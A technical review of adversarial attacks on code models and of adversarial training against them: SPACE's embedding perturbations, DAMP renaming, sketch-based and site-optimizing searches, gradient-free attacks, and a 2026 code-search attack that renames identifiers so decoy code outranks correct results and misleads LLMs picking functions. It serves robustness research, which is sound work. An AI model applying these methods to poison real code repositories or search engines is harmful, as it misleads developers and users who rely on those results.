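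Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units on each forward pass. If the selection changes between rounds, each gradient is computed on a slightly different network, and a step that raises the loss of one may not raise the loss of the next. Zhu and colleagues draw the selection once and reuse it for all $K$ rounds. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if English sentences are grammatical, reuse raised the median score from 69.31 to 71.12. Li and colleagues do not mention reusing the selection in SPACE, although they build on FreeLB.

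### SPACE's algorithm

SPACE is FreeLB with a different perturbation set and a different starting point. Rewritten in plainer notation, the algorithm that Li and colleagues print is:

```
1   for each mini-batch:
2       for each name i:  delta[i] = 0        # one row per sub-word
3       G = 0
4       for t = 1 to K:
5           D = 0                             # one row per token
6           for each token p:
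7               if p is sub-word j of name i:  D[p] = delta[i][j]
8           G = G + (weight gradient of the loss at E + D) / K
9           for each name i:
10              g = gradient of the loss at E + D for delta[i]
11              delta[i] = project(delta[i] + eta * g / norm(g))
12      weights = weights - G
```

Line 2 gives each name its own small matrix. A name with three sub-words gets three rows of 768 numbers, and all three rows share one budget.

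Lines 5 to 7 build the full perturbation. They start with a row of zeros for every token, then change only the rows for tokens that belong to names.

Line 8 is the FreeLB saving. It collects the weight gradient at the current perturbation, before the perturbation changes.

Lines 9 to 11 take one step for each name separately. Line 11 divides by the length of that name's gradient, so every name moves by the full $\eta$, however little it affects the prediction. Ordinary PGD divides by the length of the whole gradient, so the rows that affect the prediction most move furthest.

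Line 12 updates the weights but omits the learning rate, which is in the list of inputs. The condition under the projection sign refers to the old perturbation instead of the new one. Both look like typing errors. The algorithm also creates one set of perturbations per mini-batch but doesn't specify whether two programs in the batch that both have a variable called `i` share a perturbation for it, which anyone writing the code would have to decide. Separate perturbations seem right, since the worst change to `i` in one program may not be the worst in another.

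A name can also have a gradient of zero, for instance if all its occurrences come after the 512-token limit. Line 11 then divides by zero, unless the code skips such names or adds a small constant to the norm.

### How far the perturbations move

For defect detection, Li and colleagues set $K=3$ and $\eta=0.0005$. Together with the start at zero, this fixes the size of everything the model trains on:

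| Round | Norm of each name's perturbation during the forward pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | at most 0.001 |
| after round 3 | at most 0.0015, but the network never runs on it |

A third of the weight gradient thus comes from the original, unperturbed program. No name moves by more than 0.001. The paper gives no value for $\epsilon$, but the projection had no effect on training unless $\epsilon$ was below 0.001, in which case the perturbations were even smaller. For code search, the step was 0.00005 in nine of the twelve combinations of model and language, which limits each name's movement to 0.0001.

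At this size the loss is probably close to linear, so three short steps do little that one step of the same total length would not. There is also a simple formula for what the training then does. The perturbations in the three rounds have an average length of 0.0005, and each points roughly along the gradient, so the model is in effect minimizing

$$J + 0.0005\sum_i \lVert g^i\rVert$$

where $g^i$ is the summed gradient for name $i$ on the original program. In other words, training adds a mild penalty on the model's sensitivity to names. For the penalty to reach 0.1, the gradient norms of all the names would have to add up to 200. Anyone with the model can measure that sum in a single backward pass.

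The most important comparison is between the size of the perturbation and the distance from one name to another. There seems to be no published figure for that distance in CodeBERT's token embeddings, but anyone can compute it from the lookup table by finding, for each token that can form a name, the distance to the nearest other such token. As a rough guide, a perturbation of 0.001 spread evenly over 768 numbers changes each by about 0.00004. If two tokens differed by just 0.01 in every coordinate, they would be 0.28 apart, which is 277 times the largest perturbation SPACE allows.

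The perturbation can also be compared with the changes made by ordinary training. With the Adam optimizer, the usual choice for fine-tuning models of this kind, an update can move each number in an embedding by roughly the learning rate, which Li and colleagues set to 0.00002. An embedding of 768 numbers could therefore move by about 0.00055 in one update. The embedding of a common token may move as far in two ordinary updates as in the whole adversarial search, and five epochs of training on Devign take about 6,600 updates.

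The perturbations from SPACE's printed algorithm are therefore unlikely to come near the embedding of a different name. Li and colleagues describe them as "basically the worst-case ones", and Han and colleagues also called SPACE's examples worst-case in 2026. They may be close to the worst within 0.001, but we can infer little about renaming from that. Yet Li and colleagues report that this training improves accuracy and lowers attack success rates (see a later section). Either very small perturbations are enough to help, or the gains have another cause, or the experiments used larger perturbations than the printed algorithm would produce.

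Checking the starting point and the value of $\epsilon$ in their released code should settle the last possibility. The text and the algorithm both start at zero, but Li and colleagues also write that their implementation uses FreeLB, which normally starts at random. With FreeLB's start and a budget of, say, 0.15 per name, each name would begin about 0.087 from its original embedding, which is 87 times the limit calculated above. The perturbations would then be mostly random noise, shifted slightly towards higher loss. The calculations here hold only for the printed version, so we can't yet use them to judge the experiments.

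A later paper, *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), draws each name's initial perturbation at random from a normal distribution whose variance grows with the model's attention to the name. It then refines the perturbation with several normalized PGD steps and clips the result to a budget. The paper describes the embeddings as outputs of the pre-trained encoder, not entries in the lookup table. This matters because an encoder gives two occurrences of the same name different vectors, depending on the surrounding code.

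### Budgets per name and per matrix

Under SPACE's budget per name, a name that occurs $c$ times contributes a norm of up to $\sqrt{c}\,\epsilon$ to the full matrix, so one that occurs nine times contributes up to $3\epsilon$. Ordinary adversarial training, which Li and colleagues use as their main comparison, limits the whole matrix to a single $\epsilon$. With $m$ names of one token each, occurring $c_1,\dots,c_m$ times, SPACE's limit for the matrix is

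$$\epsilon\sqrt{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_m}$$

The same factor applies to the step size, which probably matters more than $\epsilon$ when steps are this short. Suppose a function has 150 occurrences of one-token names. A SPACE step of 0.0005 per name moves the whole matrix by about 0.006, which is 12 times as far as an ordinary PGD step with the same setting. The ordinary step is also spread over all the other tokens. If Li and colleagues used the same step size for both methods, SPACE had a much stronger adversary in this sense. A fair comparison would match the norm of the whole matrix, or tune the step size separately for each method and report both values.

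This conversion also makes it possible to compare SPACE with FreeLB, whose settings apply to the whole matrix. The last column below is an upper limit because it assumes that every step points in the same direction as the initial perturbation.

| Method and task | Budget $\epsilon$ | Step | $K$ | Largest norm of the matrix in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB, sentiment (SST-2) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.45 |
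| FreeLB, entailment (RTE) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.147 |
| FreeLB, pronouns (WNLI) | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.01 |
| SPACE, defects, 150 name occurrences | not given | 0.0005 per name | 3 | 0.012 |

SPACE's total is 12 to 37 times smaller than FreeLB's on the first two tasks and slightly larger on the third, so perturbations of this size have a precedent, though they are at the low end. The comparison is rough because FreeLB's values are for RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers, while CodeBERT has the architecture of the smaller RoBERTa model. Zhu and colleagues note that the random start lets a perturbation reach $\epsilon$ even when the steps alone are too short. For RTE, the perturbations that the model trains on fall slightly short of $\epsilon$, because the start contributes about 0.087 and the two useful steps at most 0.06.

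Even a budget in the right units may constrain some names more than others. In code2seq, a model that describes code in words, *STRATA* (2020) reports that embedding norms are small for rare tokens, large for frequent ones, and small again for the most frequent. In the language model BERT, rare words lie far from the origin and from one another, according to *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). An $\epsilon$ that reaches several neighbours of a common name might therefore reach none of a rare one's.

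The pattern differs between these two models, so it is safer to measure it in the model being used than to assume either. One remedy is to set each name's budget as a fraction of the distance to its nearest permitted replacements. *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA* (2021) describes a learned alternative, a noise generator that came to perturb rare, isolated words more than common words in crowded regions of the embedding space.

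### Does PGD solve the maximization?

Li and colleagues write that it is "proved in literature" that PGD can solve the inner maximization, but the paper they cite, by Mądry and colleagues, supports this only with the image experiments mentioned in the previous section. In 20 runs from random starting points around the same image, the loss rose steadily, levelled off after a few steps and ended at similar values. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from such results that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima.

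Their test results show how much measured accuracy can depend on search effort, because the shorter searches missed perturbations that fool the network. The MNIST network's accuracy was 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. On CIFAR10, increasing the steps from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

Zhu and colleagues provide evidence from a setting closer to code models. They ran PGD on the word embeddings of RoBERTa from 100 random starts, with steps of 0.005 and a budget of 1% of the norm of the embedding matrix, and reached almost the same loss each time. They concluded that PGD reliably finds the maximum for these models, and used 2,000 steps per example to measure it. However, isolated higher maxima remain possible here too, the texts were in English, and the budget covered every token. Nobody seems to have published the same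 check for a code model with shared perturbations on names, although it would take little compute.

None of these experiments supports a search that takes only three short steps from a single starting point at zero. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier findings that PGD training with few steps can leave a model with an irregular loss surface that stronger attacks exploit.

An adversary who perturbs embeddings is stronger than one who changes text only if the ball is large enough to contain the text changes as well. In the toy example, a budget of 1 was too small to include `mp3`. The paper calls the embedding adversary "strictly stronger" without this condition, on the grounds that vectors allow changes that words do not.

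### Signs of a failed search

A failed search underestimates the worst-case loss, so the model looks more robust than it is. Several checks on a few dozen programs will catch most problems.

- The loss does not rise from one round to the next. Occasional dips are normal when steps are long, but a flat or falling curve suggests a wrong sign, a disconnected gradient, or steps so long that they overshoot.
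- The loss is still climbing when the search stops. More steps, or longer ones, would find a worse perturbation. A good search levels off, and doubling $K$ then changes little.
- Different starting points lead to clearly different final losses. Keep the highest, and add restarts until it stops increasing.
- Random noise of the same norm does about as well. In thousands of dimensions a working gradient step should beat it easily.
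- Rows that should be zero are not. Print the tokens whose rows have changed, and check that no keyword, operator or padding token is among them. (Padding fills short programs up to the length of the longest in the batch.) A random start over the whole matrix will perturb padding unless the code masks it, and those rows then use up part of a whole-matrix budget.
- Occurrences of the same name have different perturbations. The usual cause is a tokenizer that splits a name differently after a space than after a bracket, so that the code treats it as two names or lines up the wrong sub-words.
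- The result for one program depends on which others are in its batch. The code is probably computing the norm over the whole batch, in which case the program with the largest gradient takes most of the step.
- The perturbation disappears in rounding. An embedding entry near 0.05 in the 16-bit format bfloat16 can change only in jumps of about 0.00024, so SPACE's changes of about 0.00004 per number would mostly vanish. Adding the perturbation in 32-bit precision does not help if the next operation rounds the sum.
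- The result changes a great deal with small changes in $K$ or $\eta$. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* reports less of this sensitivity for a search that tries to shift the encoder's output vectors instead of attacking only the final prediction.
- The projection never acts. This may be deliberate, since Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, mention studies that removed the projection and searched for longer. But $\epsilon$ then no longer describes the perturbations, and the number to report is the norm they actually reached.

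## Searching for renamings and insertions in real code

A search for a program that fools the model has to choose among real names. There are usually too many renamings to try them all, and the problem is PSPACE-hard when the search allows arbitrary sequences of edits. The gradient with respect to the embeddings gives a quick estimate of how each name would affect the model's loss, so the search can run the model on only the most promising names.

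### Scoring a replacement

Suppose a name has the embedding $e_{\text{old}}$ and occurs at the positions in a set $P$, and let $g_p$ be the gradient of the loss for row $p$. Renaming moves each of those rows by $e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}$ and leaves the other rows alone. If the loss were linear, it would change by

$$J(E')-J(E)\;\approx\;(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot\sum_{p\in P} g_p$$

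The right-hand side is the first-order score of the replacement. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives it in this form, with a search engine's similarity score in place of the loss. A single backward pass gives the gradients, and multiplying the lookup table by their sum scores every token in the vocabulary without running the model separately for each. If a name has several sub-words, each gets its own score.

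The estimate can go badly wrong when the new name is far from the old one. The toy model from the earlier sections can't show this, because its loss depends only on $w\cdot v$, so the name with the highest score always has the highest loss. Adding a curved term changes that:

$$z = 2v_1 - v_2 + (v_1-1)^2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-z)}$$

At `width`, which has the embedding $(1,\ 0.5)$, the new term and its slope are both zero. The loss there is still 0.20 and the gradient is still $(-0.36,\ 0.18)$. Here are three candidate names, again with invented coordinates:

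| Candidate | Embedding | Distance from `width` | First-order score | Actual change in loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `breadth` | $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | right |
| `mp3` | $(-0.2,\ 1.4)$ | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.69 | wrong |
| `extent` | $(-2.0,\ 3.0)$ | 3.9 | 1.55 | −0.07 | right |

For `breadth` the score is $(-0.4)(-0.36)+(0.3)(0.18)=0.20$, which is close to the true value. The name `extent` has by far the highest score, but it makes the model slightly more confident in the right answer. It is far enough away that the squared term grows to 9 and outweighs the change estimated from the gradient. A search that tried only the top-scoring name would fail here, while one that ran the model on the top two names would find `mp3`.

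### Renaming by gradient: DAMP

Yefet and colleagues call their search DAMP, for Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs. It represents a name as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for that name and a 0 for every other name in the vocabulary, and multiplies this vector by the lookup table to get the name's embedding. Unlike an index, the vector's entries can change by small amounts, so the loss can have a nonzero gradient with respect to them. The gradient for name $j$ is $e_j\cdot g$, where $g$ is the summed gradient. This differs from the first-order score only by $e_{\text{old}}\cdot g$, which is the same for every candidate, so both rank the names identically.

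The formula as printed adds $\eta$ times the gradient to the one-hot vector and picks the largest entry. The current name's entry starts 1 higher than the others, so the formula picks another name only if $\eta$ times that name's score is more than 1. With a small $\eta$, the search would keep choosing the current name. Excluding the current name from the choice avoids this.

DAMP renames one variable and runs the model to see whether the prediction changes. If not, it computes a new gradient at the new name and tries again. The width of the search is the number of top-scoring names it tries at each step, and the depth is the number of steps. For code2vec both were 2, which allows at most six names. To insert code instead, DAMP adds a declaration of an unused variable to the end of the method, gives the variable a random name, and then searches for a better one.

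On Java methods that code2vec had labelled correctly, renaming one variable to a name chosen using gradients changed the prediction 94.0% of the time. Random names changed it 65.9% of the time with the same number of tries, so much of the weakness can be found without gradients. Inserting an unused variable changed the prediction 78.2% of the time with gradient-chosen names and 45.1% with random ones. Yefet and colleagues suggest that insertion is less effective because it affects only a small part of the code, while renaming changes every occurrence of a name.

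Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder. Across ten target labels, renaming succeeded between 17% and 90% of the time. A simple counting method did better than the gradient on four of the ten. It chose the name that, in the training data, appeared most exclusively in methods with the target label.

Two graph neural networks were more robust to DAMP. Their task was to fill a blank in a C# program with the right variable, and the attack renamed an unrelated variable to cause a wrong choice. Because these networks process names character by character, DAMP uses the gradient to rank characters instead of whole names. It succeeded 42.0% of the time against GGNN and 16.5% against GNN-FiLM, even with ten steps for GNN-FiLM. Random character changes succeeded about 4% of the time. The robustness may not come from the graph structure, since these models choose among only two to five variables,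 while code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names and so has many more ways to be wrong.

### Program sketches

DAMP makes a single renaming or insertion. To search over several kinds of edit, Ramakrishnan and colleagues first apply the edits without choosing any names. The result is a program sketch, meaning a program with holes in it:

```
if (HOLE1 > 0) HOLE2 = false;
```

Their search then proceeds as follows:

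1. Take the original program as the best one so far.
2. For each sequence of $k$ transformations, apply the sequence to get a sketch.
3. Put a placeholder token in each hole, run the model forward and backward, and average the gradient over all occurrences of that hole.
4. Fill each hole with the token that the gradient ranks highest, using different tokens for different holes.
5. Run the model on the finished program, and keep it if its loss is the highest so far.

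Averaging over occurrences gives the same ranking as summing. A bigger difference from DAMP is that this search computes the gradient only once, at the placeholder's embedding. That embedding may be far from any real name's, which makes the estimate less reliable, as the `extent` example shows. Step 5 at least discards programs where the filling lowered the loss.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the search on two models that predict a method's name from its body. Seq2seq processes the program as a sequence of tokens, and code2seq processes sampled paths through its syntax tree. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model predicted. Without an attack, seq2seq scored 37.8 and code2seq scored 41.4 on a set of Java methods. The table gives the drop in F1 points when the search could use only one kind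 of edit.

| Edit | seq2seq, random filling | seq2seq, gradient filling | code2seq, random filling | code2seq, gradient filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Replace true or false by an equivalent test | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
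| Unroll a while loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrap the body in try/catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |

Gradient filling always does at least as much damage as random filling, and often several times as much. Unrolling a loop leaves no hole to fill, so the gradient and random results are the same. In the try/catch edit, the hole is the name of the caught exception, and choosing that single word by gradient lowers seq2seq's score by 9.4 points. Renaming looks weak partly because each edit changes only one randomly chosen name, and a method without local variables has none to change.

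When the search could take the worst of all eight edits for each method, random filling lowered seq2seq's F1 from 37.8 to 29.5, and gradient filling lowered it to 23.3. Code2seq's F1 fell from 41.4 to 29.5 with random filling and to 24.6 with gradient filling. The "random" adversary fills in the edits at random but still picks the most harmful one, and that choice alone accounts for more than half of the total drop in both models.

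There are 32,768 possible sequences of five edits, too many to try them all, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues sampled ten for each method. The gradient search then lowered F1 to 11.5 for seq2seq and 15.5 for code2seq. To check the sampling, they increased it from ten sequences to fifty on a seq2seq model they had trained to resist such attacks. This lowered the model's F1 from 29.7 to 27.4, with each extra ten sequences having less effect than the ten before. But fifty is only 0.15% of the possible sequences, and a guided search might find sequences that lower F1 further.

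### Choosing where and what together

Ramakrishnan's group chooses the place for each edit at random. Srikant and colleagues optimize the place as well. They call each location where an edit could go a site, and use two sets of variables. The variable $z_i$ is 1 if the adversary changes site $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ is a one-hot vector for the token to put there. The altered program is

$$\mathcal{P}' = (1-z)\cdot\mathcal{P} + z\cdot u, \qquad \sum_i z_i\le k$$

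To make the problem differentiable, they let these variables take any value between 0 and 1, as long as the entries of each $u_i$ sum to 1. A site can then be 65% selected, and its new token can be 70% one name and 30% another. The network receives the corresponding weighted average of embeddings, which is a point in the convex hull described earlier, with the whole vocabulary as the list of substitutes. Every discrete choice of sites and tokens is a corner of this relaxed set, so the search does not exclude any names, as a search restricted to a ball could.

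Projected gradient steps then work as before, with a different projection. If the entries of $z$ add up to more than $k$, the projection subtracts the same number from each entry and clips the results to between 0 and 1, with the number chosen so that they sum to $k$. With $k=1$, for example, $(0.9,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$ becomes $(0.65,\ 0.35,\ 0)$ after subtracting 0.25 and clipping. Each $u_i$ needs a similar projection that makes its entries sum to 1. The printed solution assigns the two projections to the wrong variables, so an implementation needs to swap them.

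The search ends by treating the fractions as probabilities and drawing real sites and tokens from them. In the example, independent draws would select both of the first two sites 23% of the time, which breaks the limit of one, and neither site equally often. An implementation must discard draws that exceed the limit, and it makes sense to draw several times and keep the program with the highest loss.

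Srikant and colleagues compare two ways of running the search:

- Joint optimization updates $z$ and $u$ in the same step.
- Alternating optimization updates $z$ with $u$ fixed, then $u$ with $z$ fixed. Each round costs twice as much, but the search levelled off after about 3 rounds instead of nearly 10, and it usually ended at a better attack.

They also found that the loss was jagged, so the gradient at one point was a poor predictor of the loss nearby. They therefore used randomized smoothing, which replaces the loss with its average over ten random points near the current one. They applied the noise only to $u$, where it helped most.

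Their experiments used a seq2seq model that predicts function names. The baseline below is the method of Ramakrishnan's group, which uses gradients to fill randomly chosen sites. Each number is a success rate in percent.

| Search | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites and tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Baseline | 19.9 | 37.5 | 22.9 | 33.2 |
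| Joint | 23.3 | 42.0 | 23.3 | 33.7 |
| Alternating | 23.2 | 43.5 | 26.0 | 33.4 |
| Joint, smoothed | 24.0 | 48.7 | 26.7 | 38.3 |
| Alternating, smoothed | 30.3 | 51.7 | 29.1 | 40.5 |

These rates are the share of words in function names that the model gets wrong after the attack, tested only on functions whose whole name it had predicted correctly before. Because they are calculated over words rather than programs, they aren't directly comparable with DAMP's success rates or with those for defect detection.

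Srikant and colleagues say their attack is about 1.5 times as successful as the earlier method on Python and Java. That is right only for one site in Python, where the ratio is 1.52; it is 1.38 for five sites, and 1.27 and 1.22 for Java. The paper presents the choice of sites as a central advance, but smoothing contributes more in all four cases. With the alternating search, better sites add 0.3 to 6.0 points over the baseline, and smoothing adds another 3.1 to 8.2.

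The smoothed search also needs much more computation. Three alternating rounds with ten noisy points each take at least 30 gradient computations per program, whereas Ramakrishnan's group computes one for each sketch. The baseline did not improve with more iterations, but a fairer baseline would use the same amount of computation to try 30 different sets of random sites and keep the worst result.

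The row of zeros is hard to believe, because it would mean that random changes at five sites never altered one correct word in about 2,800 Python programs. Random names made code2vec mispredict most of the time, and random filling lowered the F1 of the seq2seq model from Ramakrishnan's group by up to 4 points with a single edit.

Srikant and colleagues also trained a model on Python code in which placeholders replaced all variable and parameter names, an experiment that bears on whether the models simply rely too much on names. The smoothed alternating attack still succeeded 31.4% of the time with one site. Removing names from the training data therefore did not protect the model, although the real names in the test code may also cause errors in a model trained this way.

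### Searches that need no gradient

A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model robust, so researchers also test models with searches that don't use it. Three of these searches appear repeatedly in the literature on code.

MHM takes its name from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general random sampling method. It proposes a random new name for a variable and runs the model. If the new name makes the correct label less likely, MHM keeps it. If the new name makes the correct label more likely, MHM still keeps it sometimes, which lets it escape dead ends. In the basic form of the rule, the chance of keeping such a name is the new probability of a wrong answer divided by the old one. For example, if the probability of the correct label rises from 0.80 to 0.84, the probability of a wrong answer falls from 0.20 to 0.16, and MHM keeps the name with probability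 0.8. Wang and colleagues list MHM among the methods that use gradients, although this rule doesn't use them.

ALERT first restricts the candidates to names that fit the surrounding code, which it generates with a masked language model, a network trained to fill in hidden words. It then replaces variables one at a time, starting with those that affect the prediction most. If that fails, it uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of complete renamings, combines and mutates them, and retains the ones that most reduce the probability of the correct label. ALERT's candidates are more plausible than random names, so its successes are more worrying for ordinary code. But it can miss harmful names that the language model doesn't generate.

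The method in *STRATA* doesn't run the model during the search. It picks a random local variable and renames it using tokens whose embeddings have the largest norms. Since frequent tokens tend to have large norms in code2seq, an attacker without access to the embeddings can use frequency in the training data instead. Code2seq represents a name as the sum of the embeddings of its first five tokens, so the attack can also repeat one token five times to get a vector five times as long as that token's embedding.

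On Java methods with a local variable, code2seq's F1 was 36.9 without an attack. Repeating a high-norm token five times lowered it to 21.4, and repeating a frequent one lowered it to 23.1. *STRATA* also compares this attack with the gradient-based variable renaming of Ramakrishnan's group on a wider set of methods. The model kept 74% of its F1 under the repeated-token attack and 94% under the gradient attack, and *STRATA* concludes that the simpler repeated-token attack is better.

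That comparison mixes the choice of tokens with the length of the names, because the gradient attack puts only one token in each hole. With one high-norm token instead of five, F1 fell only from 36.9 to 36.2, so the model kept 98% of its score. At equal length, the gradient seems to choose better names, and the high-norm attack's advantage comes from allowing longer ones. The high-norm attack is still a useful test because it takes almost no compute, and a model that fails it doesn't need to be tested with a more sophisticated search.

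### Code search in 2026

The attacks described so far target models that label or name a piece of code. In code search, an embedding model instead turns the query and each piece of code into separate vectors, and the search engine ranks the code by how similar its vector is to the query's. Wang and colleagues rename identifiers in irrelevant code so that it ranks highly for a chosen query.

They compute the first-order score for each sub-word of each name and add a second term, which is 0.1 times the candidate's similarity to the closest word in the query. Three restrictions keep the code working and reasonably natural:

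- Every occurrence of a name changes in the same way, even where the tokenizer has attached a bracket or a space to it.
- Different names stay different. A standard matching procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, assigns the replacement tokens so that no two original tokens get the same one and the total score is as high as possible.
- Names keep their style, such as underscores or capital letters inside a word.

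The total score assumes that the effects of separate replacements add up, which is true of the linear approximation but not of the network itself. This shows in the results, where the average similarity stopped rising after about three rounds and began to fluctuate. Wang and colleagues therefore run five rounds and keep the best version found, which may be the original.

Most of the attacks were computed on CodeT5+, a model with 110 million parameters, and the resulting code was then tried on OASIS (1.5 billion parameters), Nomic-embed-code (7.1 billion) and Voyage-code-3, a closed commercial model. The data came from CosQA, a set of 500 queries and 500 pieces of Python code. The last three columns give the mean reciprocal rank as a percentage without an attack, with 1% of the code altered, and with 10% altered.

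| Model | Similarity of right code | Similarity of irrelevant code | Average rise from the attack | No attack | 1% altered | 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 74.1 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| OASIS | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 80.6 | 36.3 | 6.0 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 83.0 | 31.8 | 6.0 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 87.1 | 43.2 | 9.5 |

The similarity scores explain the collapse. On CodeT5+, an average attack raises the score of irrelevant code from 0.21 to about 0.60, above the 0.54 of a typical right answer. On the other three models, the altered code scores just below the right answer on average, but with dozens of altered pieces, some will score above it.

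But the experiment is harsh, because each query has its own copy of the collection, in which the attacker has tailored all of the altered code to that query. Altering 10% of the collection produces about 50 decoys. If all of them outrank the right answer, its reciprocal rank is at most 1/51, or about 2%, which is roughly CodeT5+'s score.

A second experiment ran 20 queries against one shared collection of 500 pieces of code, 20 of them altered. The mean reciprocal rank fell by 38.2 points on CodeT5+, 11.9 on OASIS and 14.4 on Nomic-embed-code. The right answer nearly always stayed in the top five. With only 20 queries, a single answer slipping from first place to second lowers the mean by 2.5 points, so the smaller drops are imprecise. This setup is closer to what an attacker could do to a public search engine, and the damage to models other than CodeT5+ was much smaller. The attack was also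 weaker on a C++ dataset, where altering 10% of the code for each query lowered the scores of all three models by between 21 and 30 points.

Wang and colleagues also gave the altered code to two large language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Each model had to pick which of a set of candidate functions matched a description, and the attack had altered two of the candidates. Accuracy was 92% to 99% without the attack and fell by 14 to 22 percentage points with it, across five programming languages.

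Their ablation may explain why the attack transfers so well. The table shows the average rise in similarity on CosQA when they removed one part of the method.

| Version | CodeT5+ | Nomic-embed-code |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.389 | 0.393 |
| Without the gradient | 0.309 | 0.354 |
| Without similarity to the query's words | 0.309 | 0.227 |
| Without the style restriction | 0.395 | 0.400 |

On CodeT5+ the gradient and the query's words matter equally. On Nomic-embed-code, losing the gradient weakens the attack by 0.04, and losing the query's words weakens it by 0.17. Most of what transfers therefore comes from the attack putting words related to the query into the names, where both models give them a lot of weight, rather than from a subtle flaw shared by the two networks. That is a serious weakness in a search engine, but it differs from the worst case for a particular model's weights.

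The attacks also worked on reworded queries, though less evenly than Wang and colleagues suggest. On CosQA the rise was nearly as large as with the original wording, but on the C++ data the rise for CodeT5+ was 0.11, compared with 0.27 in the main experiment.

### What rounding to a real name loses

If an embedding perturbation is less than half as long as the distance to the nearest other name, rounding it to the nearest name returns the original program. This is probably the case for SPACE's printed algorithm. Larger perturbations reach other names, but not necessarily harmful ones. In the original toy model, rounding gives the harmless `breadth`, while the first-order score picks `mp3`, which fools the model. Yefet and colleagues point out more generally that moving to a nearby name may not be the best way to follow the gradient.

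Relaxed variables have a similar problem, because a blend of two names can be harmful when neither name is. In the curved toy model, suppose the search ends with `width` half selected for replacement and `extent` as the new token. The network receives the point halfway between them, $(-0.5,\ 1.75)$, where the loss is 0.97 and the prediction is wrong. But any draw from these probabilities gives either `width`, with a loss of 0.20, or `extent`, with a loss of 0.13. The model classifies both correctly, so drawing more often doesn't help.

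A search that picks each sub-word separately may put `in` next to `put`, but a tokenizer that has `input` in its vocabulary will probably produce one token from the finished text. The embedding matrix then differs from the one the search optimized, so the loss must be measured after writing out the program, parsing it and tokenizing it again.

Requiring natural-looking names may do little to weaken the attack. In the ablation above, dropping the style restriction raised the average similarity on CodeT5+ only from 0.389 to 0.395, presumably because a large vocabulary usually offers an acceptable token with almost the same effect. The restriction made the attack stronger against the two language models because they were less likely to select code with incoherent names.

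Anyone who rounds should record the loss at the continuous optimum, the loss after rounding, and the highest loss from a direct search over names with a similar number of model runs. In the curved toy model, these losses are 0.97 for the blend, at most 0.20 after rounding, and 0.89 for `mp3`. A developer who looked only at the rounded program would wrongly conclude that the model was safe from renaming.

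## Training a code model against the worst case

To make a model resist these attacks, a developer can put the search inside the training loop. Each batch of programs then goes through four steps:

1. Run the model on the original programs to get the ordinary loss, $J_{\text{clean}}$.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search for permitted changes that raise the loss.
3. Run the model on the changed programs, with their original labels, to get $J_{\text{adv}}$.
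4. Update the weights to lower a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$J_{\text{total}} = \lambda\, J_{\text{clean}} + (1-\lambda)\, J_{\text{adv}}$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary training, and with $\lambda=0$ it is the min-max objective.

The original toy model, with weights $(2,\ -1)$ and embedding $(1,\ 0.5)$, shows the effect of one update with a step size of 1:

| Update | New weights | Loss on the original | Worst loss within a distance of 1 |
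|---|---|---|---|
| none | $(2,\ -1)$ | 0.20 | 1.13 |
| ordinary ($\lambda=1$) | $(2.18,\ -0.91)$ | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| adversarial ($\lambda=0$) | $(2.07,\ -0.36)$ | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The adversarial update lowers both losses further, partly because its gradient is three times as long. Lowering one loss hardly conflicts with lowering the other when there is a single example, but it may with thousands, because a change that protects one program can worsen the prediction for another.

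### Choices in the loop

The changed examples can be vectors or real programs. Vectors are simpler, because the gradient gives the change directly and the loop never has to rewrite code, but they can't represent inserted code or a name with more sub-words. Real programs can include both, but producing them requires running a program-analysis tool outside the network. Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoid running the tool during training by generating the program sketches in advance, so the loop only has to fill the holes.

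A stronger adversarial search trains the model on changes closer to the worst case, but it makes every update slower. The share of clean data also matters, because a model that trains only on attacked code may do worse on ordinary code. SPACE leaves one pass in three unperturbed, so its $\lambda$ is effectively 1/3. Ramakrishnan's group set $\lambda=0.4$ after trying a range of values.

The search can also run on every batch or only from time to time. *CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) finishes an ordinary pass over the training data before starting a pass on attacked programs.

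| Method | Examples | Adversary during training | Clean data | When the search runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE | vectors | three gradient passes on names | one pass in three | every batch |
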